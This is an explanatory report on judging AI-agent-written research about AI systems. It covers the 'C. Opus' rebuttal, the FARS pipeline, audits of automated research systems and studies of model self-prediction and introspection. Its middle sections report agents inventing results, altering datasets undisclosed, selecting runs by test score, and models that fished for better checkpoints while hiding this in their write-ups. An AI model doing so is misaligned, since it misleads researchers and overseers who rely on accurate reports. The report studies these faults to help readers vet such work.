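# Vetting research that AI agents write about AI agents

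## AI agents as authors and as subjects of research

An AI agent is a language model that uses tools to carry out a series of actions it chooses. It searches for papers, writes and runs code, reads the results and decides what to try next. Agents can now take a research project from first idea to finished manuscript. Many of these manuscripts are about AI systems, sometimes the same model that wrote them. Vetting such papers means working out which of their claims to believe. The usual ways of reading scientific papers help only partly, because readers normally assume that at least one author understood the experiment and looked closely at the results.

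### The "C. Opus" paper

An early case began with a study from Apple. *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025) tested "reasoning" models, which write out a long chain of intermediate steps before they answer, on puzzles that can be made progressively harder. One was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the solver moves a stack of n disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution takes 2^n − 1 moves. Another was River Crossing, in which actors and their talent agents cross a river in a small boat, and no actor may be with another actor's agent unless their own is there too. Accuracy fell to near zero once the puzzles passed a certain size. In the Tower of Hanoi, the fall began at 7 or 8 disks.

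In June 2025, *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025) replied that the design of the experiments was to blame. Version 1, posted on the public archive arXiv, listed "C. Opus" of Anthropic as first author and Alex Lawsen of Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation, as second. C. Opus was Claude Opus, Anthropic's language model. Version 2 removed the name and explained in a footnote that Lawsen thought Claude had done enough to be first author, but that arXiv's rules do not allow it.

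The reply was right about River Crossing. With a boat of k seats, the puzzle has a solution only if k is at least 4 or the number of pairs is at most 2k − 1. A three-seat boat can therefore carry at most five pairs across. Shojaee and colleagues at Apple had kept the three-seat boat for six or more pairs, so they scored models as failing unsolvable puzzles. They later dropped those cases, but pointed out that their models already failed at three pairs, which needs only 11 moves. In *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025) then reran the puzzle on solvable cases only, with a different model, Gemini 2.5 Pro. It reliably got 100 pairs across in a four-seat boat and had most trouble with four or five pairs in a three-seat one. The objection therefore mattered, because the number of pairs alone did not make the puzzle hard.

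Its treatment of the Tower of Hanoi was much weaker. It claimed that models stop at around 8 disks because they run out of room to write. The first version estimated how many tokens (the word fragments in which models read and write) a solution takes, but wrongly assumed that a model writes out the whole list of moves again after every move. At 10 tokens per move, a solution of M moves would then take 10 × (1 + 2 + … + M) tokens, or roughly 5 × (2^n)² for n disks. A limit of 64,000 tokens would allow 6 disks but not 7, which is close to where the scores collapsed. Models actually give the final list once, which takes about 10 × (2^n − 1) tokens. Eight disks therefore need 255 moves and some 2,550 tokens, about 4% of the limit, and a solution fits within the limit for up to 12 disks.

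Lawsen concedes the point in the revised text but keeps the conclusion, now arguing that models stop early on their own. The evidence for this is thin. In *On Illusion of Thinking*, Sukhareva traced it to a single tweet showing a single output. The claim also fits poorly with Apple's data, in which the first wrong move in an 8-disk puzzle came at around move 40. If a model had only stopped early, its moves up to that point would have been correct. When Dellibarda Varela and colleagues asked Gemini for only a few moves at a time, which made length an unlikely obstacle, it still had trouble at around 8 disks.

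Even so, on 13 June, 9to5Mac's *New paper pushes back on Apple's LLM 'reasoning collapse' study* (2025) presented the paper as a detailed rebuttal. Lawsen then announced that it was a joke and, as The Decoder reported, full of errors. He had expected the first author's name to reveal the joke, but one blog post, ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Did Apple researchers overstate "The Illusion of Thinking" in reasoning models* (2025), suggested only that "C. Opus" might be the model. In *Five quick updates about that Apple reasoning paper*, Marcus compared the affair to the Sokal hoax, in which a physicist got a nonsense article published in a cultural studies journal. He also complained that people were still circulating the reply as a refutation after Lawsen had said it was a joke.

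Five months later, on 20 November 2025, Shin (2025) still discussed the rebuttal as the work of Anthropic researchers in a journal-club post also titled *The Illusion of Thinking*, and added a correction six days afterwards when a colleague at Anthropic pointed out the mistake. Perhaps the most uncomfortable reaction came from a researcher in the field, who told Lawsen that they regularly reviewed conference submissions of about this quality (Lawsen's essay, quoted in Kellogg (2025), *Claude's rebuttal to Apple's recent paper went viral*). If that is typical, a reader could not have spotted the joke by its quality. Readers could only tell the good objection from the bad one by checking both.

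### Some terms

arXiv is a preprint server, a public archive that posts papers after light screening and before peer review. It is the dominant one in physics, mathematics and computer science, according to Monperrus, in *preprint servers of AI generated papers*. Peer review is the slower process in which a journal or conference asks other researchers to judge a paper before accepting it. Posting on arXiv implies no such judgement, though readers outside a field often miss the difference.

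In this report, an agent-authored study is one in which an AI agent did most of the design, experiments and writing. The Agents4Science conference of October 2025 similarly asked for papers on which AI had acted as first author and contributed substantially to planning, execution and writing. It also required a checklist disclosing what the AI had done. *Exploring the use of AI authors and reviewers at Agents4Science* (2025) reports 315 submissions, of which 253 were complete. *Jr. AI Scientist and Its Risk Report* (2025) describes the conference as the first venue to require AI authorship.

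A computational paper's artefacts include its code, data, raw outputs, logs and random seeds, which are the numbers that fix a program's random choices so that somebody else can repeat them. Other researchers can use these artefacts to rerun an experiment, but a badly designed test can produce the same results every time. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) points out that releasing code and results does not show whether the experiment could have proved the hypothesis wrong.

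Unlike most human researchers, agents also leave a trace log, a step-by-step record of what they did, including attempts they left out of the paper. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, had a team go through their research agents' logs while the researchers who wrote the original human studies reviewed the agents' papers. *Autoreflection* (2026) applies the same idea to posts on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, by comparing an agent's account of how it worked with the traces the work left behind.

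Alignment is the problem of getting an AI system to do what people intend. The alignment evidence base is the published findings that people use to judge the safety of AI systems. It can include studies that AI agents write about AI systems.

### How much of the work the agent did

Papers "written with AI" vary widely in how much of the work the AI did. *Reliability of Claude Code as an Agentic AI Grading System* (2026) tests Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, as an exam marker. Its sole author also used Claude Code to polish the paper's language and render its figures, but the analysis and conclusions were the author's own. In *Why Does CLAUDE.md Keep Growing?* (2026), the humans supplied the theory and hypotheses and treated language models as a "compiler" for the rest. The models formalised the mathematics, wrote the experiment and analysis code, and produced first drafts that the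 humans rewrote.

*Anatomy of a Sound Neural Reasoner* (2026) goes much further. Two Claude models wrote all the code, settled the experimental protocol, ran the training, did the analysis and drafted the manuscript. The human author set the goals, made the go/no-go decisions and compared the headline numbers with the raw files, but did not review all the code line by line. This unusually specific disclosure lets readers see where an error could have survived. Automated systems such as FARS, with its corpus of 166 papers, and The AI Scientist go furthest. The AI Scientist's makers describe, in *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* (2026), a workflow that runs from idea to finished PDF with no human changes to the paper.

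Several groups have divided this range into levels, but their levels do not match. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) has six. At level 0 the AI performs only the calculations or searches that somebody requests, and at level 5 it identifies important problems itself and makes discoveries without human involvement. These levels measure human intervention, and the paper explicitly warns that they do not measure scientific merit. In *The Agentic Researcher* (2026), by contrast, the top level still includes a researcher who brings the idea, outlines the plan and checks in periodically to correct course. *AutoResearch AI* (2026) uses five levels and places The AI Scientist at the middle one, "human-verified, AI-executed".

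That placing seems to contradict The AI Scientist's makers mostly because the two use different criteria. The makers consider who worked on the manuscript. *AutoResearch AI* also considers who decides whether a finding holds up, and for The AI Scientist that is still a person. Knowing who decides is more useful to somebody vetting a paper.

Even with an agreed scale, the stated level would often be uncertain, because it nearly always comes from the people who ran the project. A team promoting an automated scientist gains from reporting little human help, while an author submitting to a server that bars AI bylines gains from reporting a lot. Outsiders can seldom check these reports. *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* says that rival systems are closed, which makes it hard to judge how often people stepped in. *The Agentic Scientist* (2026) shows how much can depend on the wording.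 Its system automated parts of a project that led to an accepted conference paper, which could be presented as a success for automation. But people thoroughly checked and edited the paper, and the team describes it as human work with the system "as a tool".

Ordinary writing help makes AI authorship even harder to define. *AI for Auto-Research* (2026) cites estimates that up to 17.5% of computer science abstracts show detectable AI modification, and a survey in which more than half of researchers reported seeking AI help with writing. It describes the boundary between acceptable support and unattributed authorship as unresolved.

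The "C. Opus" paper is a good example of how hard it is to tell from a byline who contributed what. According to the paper's own notes, Lawsen noticed the River Crossing mistake and ran the experiments, while Claude did most of the writing. The assumption behind the incorrect token count came from a human who had commented on a draft; Claude's draft had assumed slower, linear growth. This is a joke paper, so the notes should be treated with some caution, but if they are accurate, people contributed both the best point and the worst error in a paper known as the AI's.

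### Three relations between author and subject

An agent's relation to its subject also matters. It is closest when a model studies itself, as "C. Opus" did in a reply defending reasoning models against Apple's criticism. The reply reports "very high accuracy" in a small test where models, including Claude Opus 4, wrote a short program to solve the 15-disk Tower of Hanoi instead of listing the moves. According to a footnote, there were too few trials for a strong statistical result. A human author reporting a test of their own abilities would have to declare an interest. A model may or may not have anything like an interest, but its training could still bias what it writes about itself.

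A model can also study other models. In *Benchmarking locally hosted language models for journal editorial work* (2026), Claude Code built and ran a test of how well other language models handle editorial tasks, analysed the results and drafted the paper under a human's direction. Claude chose which defects to plant for the models to find, decided how to classify them, and judged which of the models' unexpected findings were real. The human author reviewed those choices. Several of Claude's intermediate conclusions were wrong. Claude caught some of these errors on re-examination, but others came to light only when the author challenged the conclusions. Anyone can rerun the scripts and get the measurements without a language model, but those measurements still depend on Claude's judgement about what counts as a defect.

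The third relation is to the agent system, meaning the model together with its memory, its tools and any other agents it works with. Bau Lab's *OpenClaw AI Agents* describes a system in which text files give a language model a lasting identity and memory, and the agent reads its identity file at the start of every session. In *Why Does CLAUDE.md Keep Growing?*, language models did much of the work of studying the memory file that coding agents read. *AutoResearch at Production Scale* (2026) examines a team of agents, made up of a researcher, a code fixer and a critic, all running on Claude models, over more than 220 experiments. People wrote that paper with editorial help from Claude. Agents also discuss agent systems outside designed studies. *How do AI agents talk about science and research?* (2026) found that scientific discussions on Moltbook often turn to the agents' own memory and identity.

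Findings about a system can easily be mistaken for findings about a model. In *Does a Tool Result Carry More Authority Than Plain Text?*, Bronder (2026) asked Claude Opus 5 to name the colour code of an item or abstain, after planting a wrong code in the conversation. When the code appeared in an earlier statement attributed to the model, Claude adopted it in none of 22 scorable trials. When the same kind of claim arrived as the result of a tool call, Claude adopted it in 14 of 24. This need not reflect special trust in tools, because in the third experiment ordinary text that the user had announced in advance led Claude to the wrong code in all 60 trials. In a separate run with a reliable checking tool, Claude used the tool every time and made no errors in 144 conversations. These results cover one model on one artificial task, but the error rate ranged from zero to 100% depending on the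 set-up, so a paper that reported the result of any one set-up as a fact about "Claude Opus 5" would mislead readers.

### Who has to decide

Preprint servers have the least time for each paper. Their moderators see only the manuscript and what the authors declare about it, and must decide long before anyone has tried to reproduce the results. Moderators who are too lax let the archive fill with unchecked papers, but being too strict shuts out sound work, and Monperrus argues that useful results from AI will be lost because there is nowhere to post them. Reviewers for journals and conferences can spend hours on a paper and sometimes get its code. Their verdict has a longer-lasting effect, because later readers take acceptance as a reason not to check the paper themselves.

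Safety researchers can spend weeks on a single result if it matters enough. Some can rerun the experiment, and a few, mostly inside the companies that build the models, can read the trace logs or examine the model directly. Safety researchers also have the most to lose from a mistake, since a false finding that a model is safe could influence how people use it. Each of these groups has to work out what it can establish about an agent-authored study with the time and access it has, and how far the study should change its members' minds.

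## How an agent produces a paper and where false claims enter

Automated research systems usually split a project into steps, give each step to a different agent and have the agents pass files to one another. A mistake in an early file can end up in the finished paper even if every later agent does its job properly. FARS, from the AI company Analemma, is a useful example because its developers published the working files along with the papers. *FARS* (Tang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes four stages: ideation, planning, experiment and writing. The writing stage starts with a separate analysis of the results.

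### From idea to manuscript

FARS began its first public run with nine broad topics, such as memory in AI agents, and was free to move beyond them. In the ideation stage, a lead agent searches papers and code repositories and writes proposals. Other agents summarise the papers, criticise the candidate ideas and decide whether to accept, revise or reject each draft. The planning stage then receives a proposal with a single hypothesis, a method, an experimental design and success criteria. The main risk at this point is that the proposal presents old work as new, because the search missed an earlier paper or the model reproduced a method from its training data. Every later agent will then build on that mistake. A project can also go ahead on a proposal that never passed the quality check, because FARS avoids endless revision by sending on its best draft after repeated rejections.

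The planning agent turns the proposal into an ordered list of experiments. The list starts with setting up the software, followed by the baselines (existing methods, for comparison) and then the new method. FARS then evaluates whether the results justify further analysis. If they don't, the project can still become a paper about a negative result. Each entry on the list has step-by-step instructions, because current models tend to attempt a long task all at once and declare it finished too early.

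FARS checks the plan's format, required fields and order of entries, but these checks can't show whether the experiment is a fair test. A plan that gives the new method more computing time than the methods it is compared with, or tests it only against outdated ones, will pass. When people later reviewed the papers, flawed experimental design was the integrity problem they described most often, in 22.7% of reviews.

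During the experiments, a control program gives the agent one item at a time. A second agent checks the plan for each item against the original proposal and must approve it before work starts. The experiment agent then writes and runs the code, saves the results and assesses its own work. The control program checks that the output is complete, but a complete file can still contain results from the wrong model or from a fraction of the data. Tang and colleagues point out that an agent may change the criteria for success or declare success on incomplete results, and that this is hard to detect because the same agent does the work and reports on it. In 22 reviews, human reviewers reported methods or baselines that did not exist or that differed from the code.

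Before the writing starts, an analysis agent decides what the paper can claim and draws up a blueprint that links each central claim to the experiments and files behind it. If the agent links a correct number to the wrong run at this stage, the resulting claim can be false. Such mix-ups seem to be common. *Beyond fabrication* (Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues, 2026) examined 256 numerical claims in 18 papers by other research agents and looked for their sources in the agents' files. About four in five of the unsupported numbers were in the files but belonged to a different experiment, metric or run. Only searching the files for each number would have missed 87–95% of these misattributions.

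Deciding what to count can matter just as much. METR (2026), an organisation that tests AI models, estimated the length of task that GPT-5.6 Sol can complete half the time. The estimate was about 11 hours if attempts to cheat counted as failures, and more than 270 hours if they counted as successes. METR reported both figures and said it was especially uncertain about the measurement. If a write-up gave only one figure, its arithmetic would be correct, but readers couldn't tell how much the result depended on how cheating was counted.

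Finally, the writing agent drafts the paper section by section from the blueprint. FARS checks the citations, compares the numbers with the source files and looks for overstated claims. Its developers separated analysis from writing so that the agent would not invent claims as it wrote. In 16 reviews, people still reported references to papers that did not exist or did not support the claim, and in 37 they reported contradictions within a paper, such as different values for the same quantity in the abstract and a table.

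### The FARS papers and their reviewers

FARS, an automated system, produced 166 papers in 417 hours, or about one every two and a half hours. The run cost around $186,000, or about $1,120 per paper. Ninety-four of the papers were on subjects outside the nine starting topics. The largest of these subjects was AI safety and alignment, with 13 papers, so an automated system can add to the safety literature even if nobody chose safety as a topic.

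Analemma recruited volunteers to review the papers, and 55 of them wrote 282 valid reviews covering 140 papers. They used the rating scale of ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. The scale runs from 0 to 10, and the threshold for acceptance is 6. The mean rating was 3.17 and the median was 2. Nobody gave a paper more than 6. Sixteen papers averaged 6, but 14 of those had only one review. Of the 95 papers with at least two reviews, only two averaged 6.

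The reviewers could also see each paper's code, logs and raw outputs, and they had to check the paper's claims against them. They recorded integrity violations in 39 of the 140 papers, or 27.9%. Only 47 reviews recorded a violation, so more than one reviewer recorded a violation in at most eight papers. Whether a paper's review recorded a violation probably depended in part on who the reviewer was. Many more reviews, 44% of the total, described at least one problem of the same general kind, but the reviewers often treated these as ordinary weaknesses.

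Analemma, the developer, ran this evaluation. It chose the reviewers and wrote the reviewing standard, and the reviewers picked which papers to review. Two of the named reviewers, Xiangkun Hu and Xiangyang Liu, also co-wrote the FARS paper. If this arrangement affected the ratings, it probably raised them, so the low average is fairly believable.

The 27.9% figure is harder to interpret because nobody knows how many failures the reviewers missed. Tang and colleagues write that the reviewers reliably caught the most serious ones, but Analemma asked each volunteer to review about five to ten papers, and a mismatch buried in the code is easy to overlook. The reviewers may also have recorded some violations by mistake, but I expect missed problems to be more common.

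Analemma later submitted three of the papers to arXiv after a brief human check of their facts, citations and agreement with the files. Analemma did not change the research itself. A reviewer had reported integrity problems in one of the three.

### Experiments on four suspected faults

Reviewers can find a false claim in a finished paper without learning how it got there. In *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025) tested two open-source systems, Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2, for four suspected faults: choosing easy benchmarks, using test data during training, choosing flattering metrics, and selecting results after seeing the test scores. They designed the experiments so that these faults would leave measurable traces.

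All the experiments used an artificial task. Each item is a row of coloured shapes, and a hidden rule determines whether the row is "accept" or "reject". A rule might require exactly three triangles and a red shape in fourth place. Because the task was new, the models could not have memorised the answers from the internet, and the researchers could control its difficulty.

To test how systems choose benchmarks, Luo and colleagues offered each system 20 datasets under random names and told it to choose four. The systems could not see how hard each dataset was, but they could see its best previous score, which was higher for easier datasets. Agent Laboratory took the first four datasets in 82% of the runs in which it made a choice, whatever order they were listed in. The AI Scientist v2 chose easy datasets more often when it could see the scores. The easiest group made up 47% of its choices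 with scores and 18% without them.

To check whether the systems used test labels in training, the researchers flipped 20% or 30% of the labels in the test data. A method that had learned the true rule could then score only about 80% or 70%, and a much higher score would suggest that the system had trained on the test labels. Neither Agent Laboratory nor The AI Scientist v2 did so in any of its 20 runs. But The AI Scientist v2 scored 97% or more in four runs because it had replaced the dataset with a smaller sample or with data it had made itself. Agent Laboratory also changed the data in two runs, and the reason logged for one of them was faster training or prototyping.

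Neither of those papers disclosed the change, and The AI Scientist v2's papers sometimes omitted it too. A reader would assume such a score came from the original test.

The researchers defined two equally reasonable measures of accuracy. Shape-weighted accuracy is Σcᵢrᵢ / Σcᵢ, where cᵢ is the number of different shapes in item i, and rᵢ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Colour-weighted accuracy uses the number of different colours instead. The researchers could make either measure lower than the other by mislabelling items with many shapes or many colours. A system that reported selectively would favour whichever measure was higher.

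Agent Laboratory mostly followed the order of the instructions. When the shape measure was listed first, the system reported only that measure in all 20 runs, even when its value was the lower of the two. When the colour measure was listed first, the system reported both in 17 of 20 runs and only the higher one in the other three, which is too few to show a habit. The AI Scientist v2 often reported both, but in 30–60% of runs, depending on the set-up, it replaced both with something else. Luo and colleagues found unexplained choices but no evidence of deliberate misuse.

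The clearest fault was post-hoc selection, which means choosing which results to report after seeing how they came out. Machine-learning researchers normally compare versions of a method on validation data and use the test data once, at the end. If they choose between versions by test score, the winner will be partly the luckiest one. Suppose that twenty versions all have a true accuracy of 80% and the test has 500 items. Chance gives each score a standard deviation of √(0.8 × 0.2 / 500), or about 1.8 percentage points, and the best of the twenty will on average come out about 3.3 points too high. (The effect is smaller if the versions tend to fail on the same items.)

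Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2 both have an internal scoring step that picks the most promising experiment. The researchers took sets of five experiments, ranked from best to worst, and reversed the order of their test scores while leaving the training and validation scores alone. If the scoring step ignored test results, its choices would have stayed the same. Instead, the share of 200 trials in which Agent Laboratory picked the top-ranked experiment fell from 78.5% to 43.5%, and for The AI Scientist v2 it fell from 82% to 31.5%. The AI Scientist v2 also picked the bottom-ranked experiment in 49% of trials, having never picked it before the swap. Avoiding suspected bugs doesn't seem to explain that result. A system that avoids experiments with excellent validation scores and a terrible test score should also avoid the reverse pattern, which The AI Scientist v2 chose about half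 the time.

This fault can occur without any intent to deceive. The designers let the scoring step see the test results, and the finished paper then reports whatever that step selected. The problem is hard to detect from the paper alone. An AI auditor did barely better than chance with the manuscript and much better with the logs and code. Automated checkers have since improved a great deal, and one model caught 99% of the errors in a benchmark of policy papers in *Verifying the Verifiers* (Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott, 2026).

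The two systems that Luo and colleagues tested date from 2025 and ran on models that newer ones have surpassed. FARS and several general-purpose coding agents have come out since then, so the exact percentages may no longer apply.

### Overclaiming by newer agents

Newer agents still write papers that do not match their own files, but the rates vary widely. In *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave brief guidelines to three coding agents: Anthropic's Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and Moonshot AI's Kimi Code. The agents did everything from the idea to the paper on their own, for about $9 per paper. Two of the researchers then compared the results and settings reported in each of the 117 papers with the code and output files.

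*Into the Unknown* (Lee, Kim et al., 2026) used harder problems. Scientists, most of them with ties to US national laboratories, proposed 15 unpublished follow-ups to their own papers and specified what a good attempt would have to achieve. Nine agents wrote a paper on each. The agents knew the integrity rules in advance, including the rule that every number had to trace back to a log. A paper failed if it broke any one of the rules.

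| Agent | Papers | What counted as a failure | Who judged | Share that failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FARS | 140 | A reviewer recorded an integrity violation | The developer's volunteers | 27.9% |
| Claude Code (Opus 4.6) | 39 | Results or settings did not match the files | The researchers | 31% |
| Codex (GPT-5.4) | 39 | Results or settings did not match the files | The researchers | 5% |
| Kimi Code (K2.5) | 39 | Results or settings did not match the files | The researchers | 77% |
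| Nine agents together | 135 | Any item on the integrity checklist failed | GPT-6 Astra | 84% |

The three coding agents had the same task and the same judges, so they are the easiest to compare. Kimi Code planned the most experiments, about 13 per project, but spent the least time on its projects. It sometimes invented results or reported baselines it had never run. Codex planned fewer than six experiments per project and usually reported them accurately, but Zhang and colleagues judged 41% of its papers too limited in scope to support much of a conclusion, compared with 26% for Claude Code. Kirgis and colleagues also found that accuracy alone does not make a paper worth publishing, since the original researchers rejected both of their agents' papers.

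The figure of 84% depends heavily on the judge. GPT-6 Astra was both the judge and the most successful author, with 11 of its 15 papers passing. When Alfaqeeh and colleagues had another company's model judge 30 of the papers again, it passed twice as many as GPT-6 Astra had, but it ranked the agents' developers in the same order. Their item-by-item review of the original verdicts showed that the judge hardly ever found overt cheating, such as test data leaking into training, and that most failures were mismatches between the paper and the work. Lee and colleagues often found claims about work that the agents had never done. This is compatible with the finding that most unsupported numbers came from the wrong place in the files, because a paper can attach a real number to a procedure that the agent never ran.

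A write-up can also mislead without stating anything false. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) reports a test in which the research group Epoch AI asked Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol to invent a new way of improving a language model after its initial training. Each had 3,000 hours of GPU time. Their methods were compared with SDPO, a recent human-developed method that neither model had seen. Fable 5's method did not help. Sol's method achieved 35% of SDPO's gain on a generous reading, but 15% after an adjustment for its slower training.

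Both models then repeated almost identical training runs so that random variation would eventually produce a better score. Their transcripts show that they recognised this would inflate the results. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved versions of the model). In its write-up, it mentioned the reruns only in passing and only for some metrics, and Sol did not mention its own. Both models also described their new mechanisms in detail, although the mechanisms had little effect, and barely acknowledged the earlier work behind them.

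Two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1, had probably seen the SDPO paper in training. Astra got the best score with a method based on a partial version of SDPO, but its write-up never mentioned SDPO. Fable 5.1 tried SDPO, gave up after several negative experiments and presented a change that contributed little to the score as its main novelty. Owen and Bye say it is unclear to what extent the earlier models' inflated results came from deliberate cheating rather than confusion or incoherent behaviour. The test also covers only one research problem. But in the transcripts, the models did not disclose problems they knew about.

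### How human researchers compare

Human researchers make many of the same mistakes, but there is little data for a direct comparison. The closest figure comes from statcheck, a program that recalculates p-values from the other statistics in a paper. A p-value measures how surprising a result would be if there were no real effect. Alfaqeeh and colleagues cite a study in which statcheck checked about 250,000 p-values in psychology and found at least one inconsistency in about half of the papers.

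That figure isn't comparable to the 84% for the nine agents, because statcheck compares numbers within a paper, whereas the judge that assessed the agents' papers could compare each paper with its code and logs. A human paper can pass statcheck and still report results from the wrong run. Running statcheck on agent-written papers would give a fairer comparison, at least in fields where papers report the statistics it needs.

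There is no comparable human rate for mismatches between a paper and its files. Human researchers rarely publish complete logs of their work, so outsiders usually cannot check which run produced a number. Zhang and colleagues included 200 human papers from ICLR in their study, but only to compare an AI reviewer's scores, and they did not inspect the files behind those papers. A similar inspection of human work might turn up a good deal of misreporting.

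Misconduct is even harder to compare, because for people it usually involves intent or recklessness. It is unclear how either standard applies to an agent that writes in its transcript that a practice inflates its score and then continues it. A system that produces a paper every two and a half hours would also make far more false claims than a human laboratory with the same error rate.

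## What a model's account of itself is worth

Someone can check an agent's report of an experiment against the logs, but a model's statements about itself are harder to check. If a model writes that it would refuse a harmful request, or that it noticed something odd in its own processing, no log records whether this is true. Researchers still collect such statements, partly because asking a model takes much less work than testing how it behaves.

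A model's self-report can be treated as data about what the model wrote or as testimony about how it behaves. One model was asked how often it would give in to a user who was wrong, and it answered "0%". The transcript is enough to confirm that the model gave this answer, but not that it never gives in.

A study written by an agent can mistake a model's answers about itself for a measure of its behavior, even if all the study's numbers are correct. Suppose an agent asks a copy of itself 100 times whether it would hide a mistake, and the copy answers "no" 97 times. The results section correctly reports 97 denials, but the abstract states that the model is honest about its mistakes 97% of the time. An auditor who only checked the figure against the logs would miss the error, because the logs do contain 97 denials.

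### Predicting one's own behaviour

*Strangers to Themselves* (Blandfort and Pawar, 2026) tested how well models can predict their own behavior. Its nine evaluations covered demographic bias, factual knowledge, giving in to pushback, lying under pressure, cheating for points, misuse of forbidden tools and the conduct of agents in longer tasks. The twelve model entries were six small or mid-sized models, plus Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, with those three entered both with reasoning on and with it off.

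The researchers divided each evaluation into conditions, which in the pushback test were exam subjects. For each subject, they measured how often a model abandoned a correct answer when the user insisted on a different one, then asked the model to predict that rate. They then calculated the correlation between the predicted and measured rates. A correlation of +1 would mean that the predictions rose and fell exactly in line with the behaviour, and 0 would mean that there was no linear relationship. Llama 3.3 70B predicted 0% for every subject, which scores zero because identical predictions don't show where the model is more likely to give in.

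The table shows the average correlations across models and evaluations.

| Information given | Model asked about itself | Model asked about capable AI agents in general | Answers from other models |
|---|---|---|---|
| A description of the situation | +0.04 | +0.16 | +0.10 (their average answer about themselves) |
| The model's measured rates in other conditions | +0.19 | not tested | +0.28 (Claude Sonnet 4 as an outside analyst) |
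| The exact test items | +0.24 | +0.28 | +0.35 (their average answer about themselves) |

The +0.24 has to be compared with the middle column before it can be read as modest self-knowledge. The two questions use the same test items and differ only in whose behaviour the model has to predict. If a model knew something particular about itself, its predictions should get worse when the question is about AI agents in general. They did not get worse. Asking about the model itself changed the correlation by −0.03 (95% confidence interval −0.10 to +0.03), so any advantage is probably very small.

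One loophole is that a model asked to predict what AI agents in general would do might work out what it would do itself and give that as its answer. Blandfort and Pawar saw signs of this in their development data. When models predicted another model's scores on the knowledge test, their answers fitted their own scores (+0.28) better than the other model's (+0.21). To check for this in the final test data, they compared each model's answers about itself with the behaviour of every model. The answers fitted the model's own behaviour at +0.27 and other models' behaviour at +0.25, a much smaller gap than private self-knowledge should have produced.

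The +0.35 in the last column is less striking than it looks, since averaging several models' answers cancels out some of their individual errors.

These results also mean less when a model behaves like other models, because it has less to know that is specific to itself. Blandfort and Pawar estimate the share of a model's behaviour that is specific to it as 1 − (r/c)², where r is the correlation between its rates and the other models' average rates, and c is the highest correlation that measurement noise allows. The share is about 0.04 for factual knowledge, because models find the same subjects hard, so a failure of self-knowledge there means little. It is about 0.97 for a test of whether an airline agent breaks company policy. But the models in that test saw only the opening of a long interaction, so they may have failed because the rest was hard to foresee.

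The bias tests and the pushback test fall between these extremes. On them, the models' predictions added a little to what the other models' behaviour already showed. This could reflect slight self-knowledge or just careful reading of the questions.

The one clear effect of asking models about themselves was to make their answers more flattering. On the six evaluations where a high rate is harmful, models that had only a description predicted rates 15 percentage points lower for themselves than for AI agents in general. With the exact items, the gap was 9 points. On the knowledge test, where a high score is good, models rated themselves 7 points higher. The researchers added this comparison after seeing the test results, so the evidence for it is weaker than the evidence for the claims they had fixed in advance. Even so, a model's "I would not do that" is poor reassurance. In the test of forbidden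 tools, models denied almost everything and understated their actual rate by 42 points on average.

Larger models did not do detectably better, although the uncertainty was wide. When Blandfort and Pawar fine-tuned four models on records of the models' own behaviour, the models improved only at predicting that kind of behaviour. The training also changed the behaviour, so the models were then partly describing what they had been like before.

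In this study too, Claude Code wrote software, ran experiments, helped to interpret the results and drafted text, while the human authors made the design and statistical decisions. They published the data, and before scoring the test set they fixed 13 claims, of which nine held, one held partly and three did not. An appendix mistakenly describes a correlation of −0.04 as moderate and lists +0.48 among the weaker results. Scripts generate all the paper's numbers, so they may have updated these figures after somebody wrote the sentence. The main findings do not depend on that sentence.

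### The evidence for introspection

Models have done better at narrower tasks. In an early experiment summarised in *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), Binder and colleagues fine-tuned a model to predict its own behaviour in hypothetical situations, and it did so more accurately than a second model trained on records of the first model's behaviour. This suggests the first model had privileged access, meaning information about itself that an outside observer with the same evidence would lack.

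That result is compatible with the weak correlations above. Binder and colleagues asked about a model's response to one prompt, which it can work out by processing that prompt, whereas Blandfort and Pawar asked about rates across many situations. They suggest that no single pass through the network contains such a rate. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) also notes that the model in Binder and colleagues' study may have succeeded by simulating its own response. Simulation could still be useful, but it is more like trying something out than examining one's own mind.

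A model can sometimes describe itself correctly without privileged access to its own workings. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) discusses a model that wrote a sentence and then correctly identified its own temperature, the setting that controls how random its word choices are. Another model could work out the temperature just as well from the same text.

The best-known evidence for introspection comes from Anthropic's 2025 work. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) tested whether a model would notice a change to its internal state. He first recorded the model's activations, the numbers inside the network, as it processed "Tell me about" followed by a word. He then subtracted the average activations for other words to get a pattern that represented that word's concept. Finally, he added this pattern to the activations while asking the model whether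 it detected an "injected thought".

At the best layer and strength, Claude Opus 4.1 reported the injection and named the concept about 20% of the time. It never reported an injection in 100 trials without one. A successful response had to report the injection before mentioning the word, so the model could not have inferred the injection from its own text. Injecting the same patterns did not make the model more likely to say yes to unrelated questions, which rules out a general bias towards yes as the explanation.

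Lindsey acknowledges that the model failed on most trials. He also acknowledges that, although its reports depended on the injected pattern, he did not directly show that it had an internal representation of its own state. The model also added details that the experiment can't verify, such as describing the injected concept as "overly intense". A single response can therefore contain both a correct detection and an invented description.

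Other researchers have since found that open models can detect injections too, including a Qwen model in *Latent Introspection* (2026). But researchers disagree about what the models detect. In *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, Lederman and Mahowald (2026) found that models often noticed an injection but named the wrong concept, most commonly "apple". They argue that a model names the right concept only because the injection makes the model more likely to talk about that concept.

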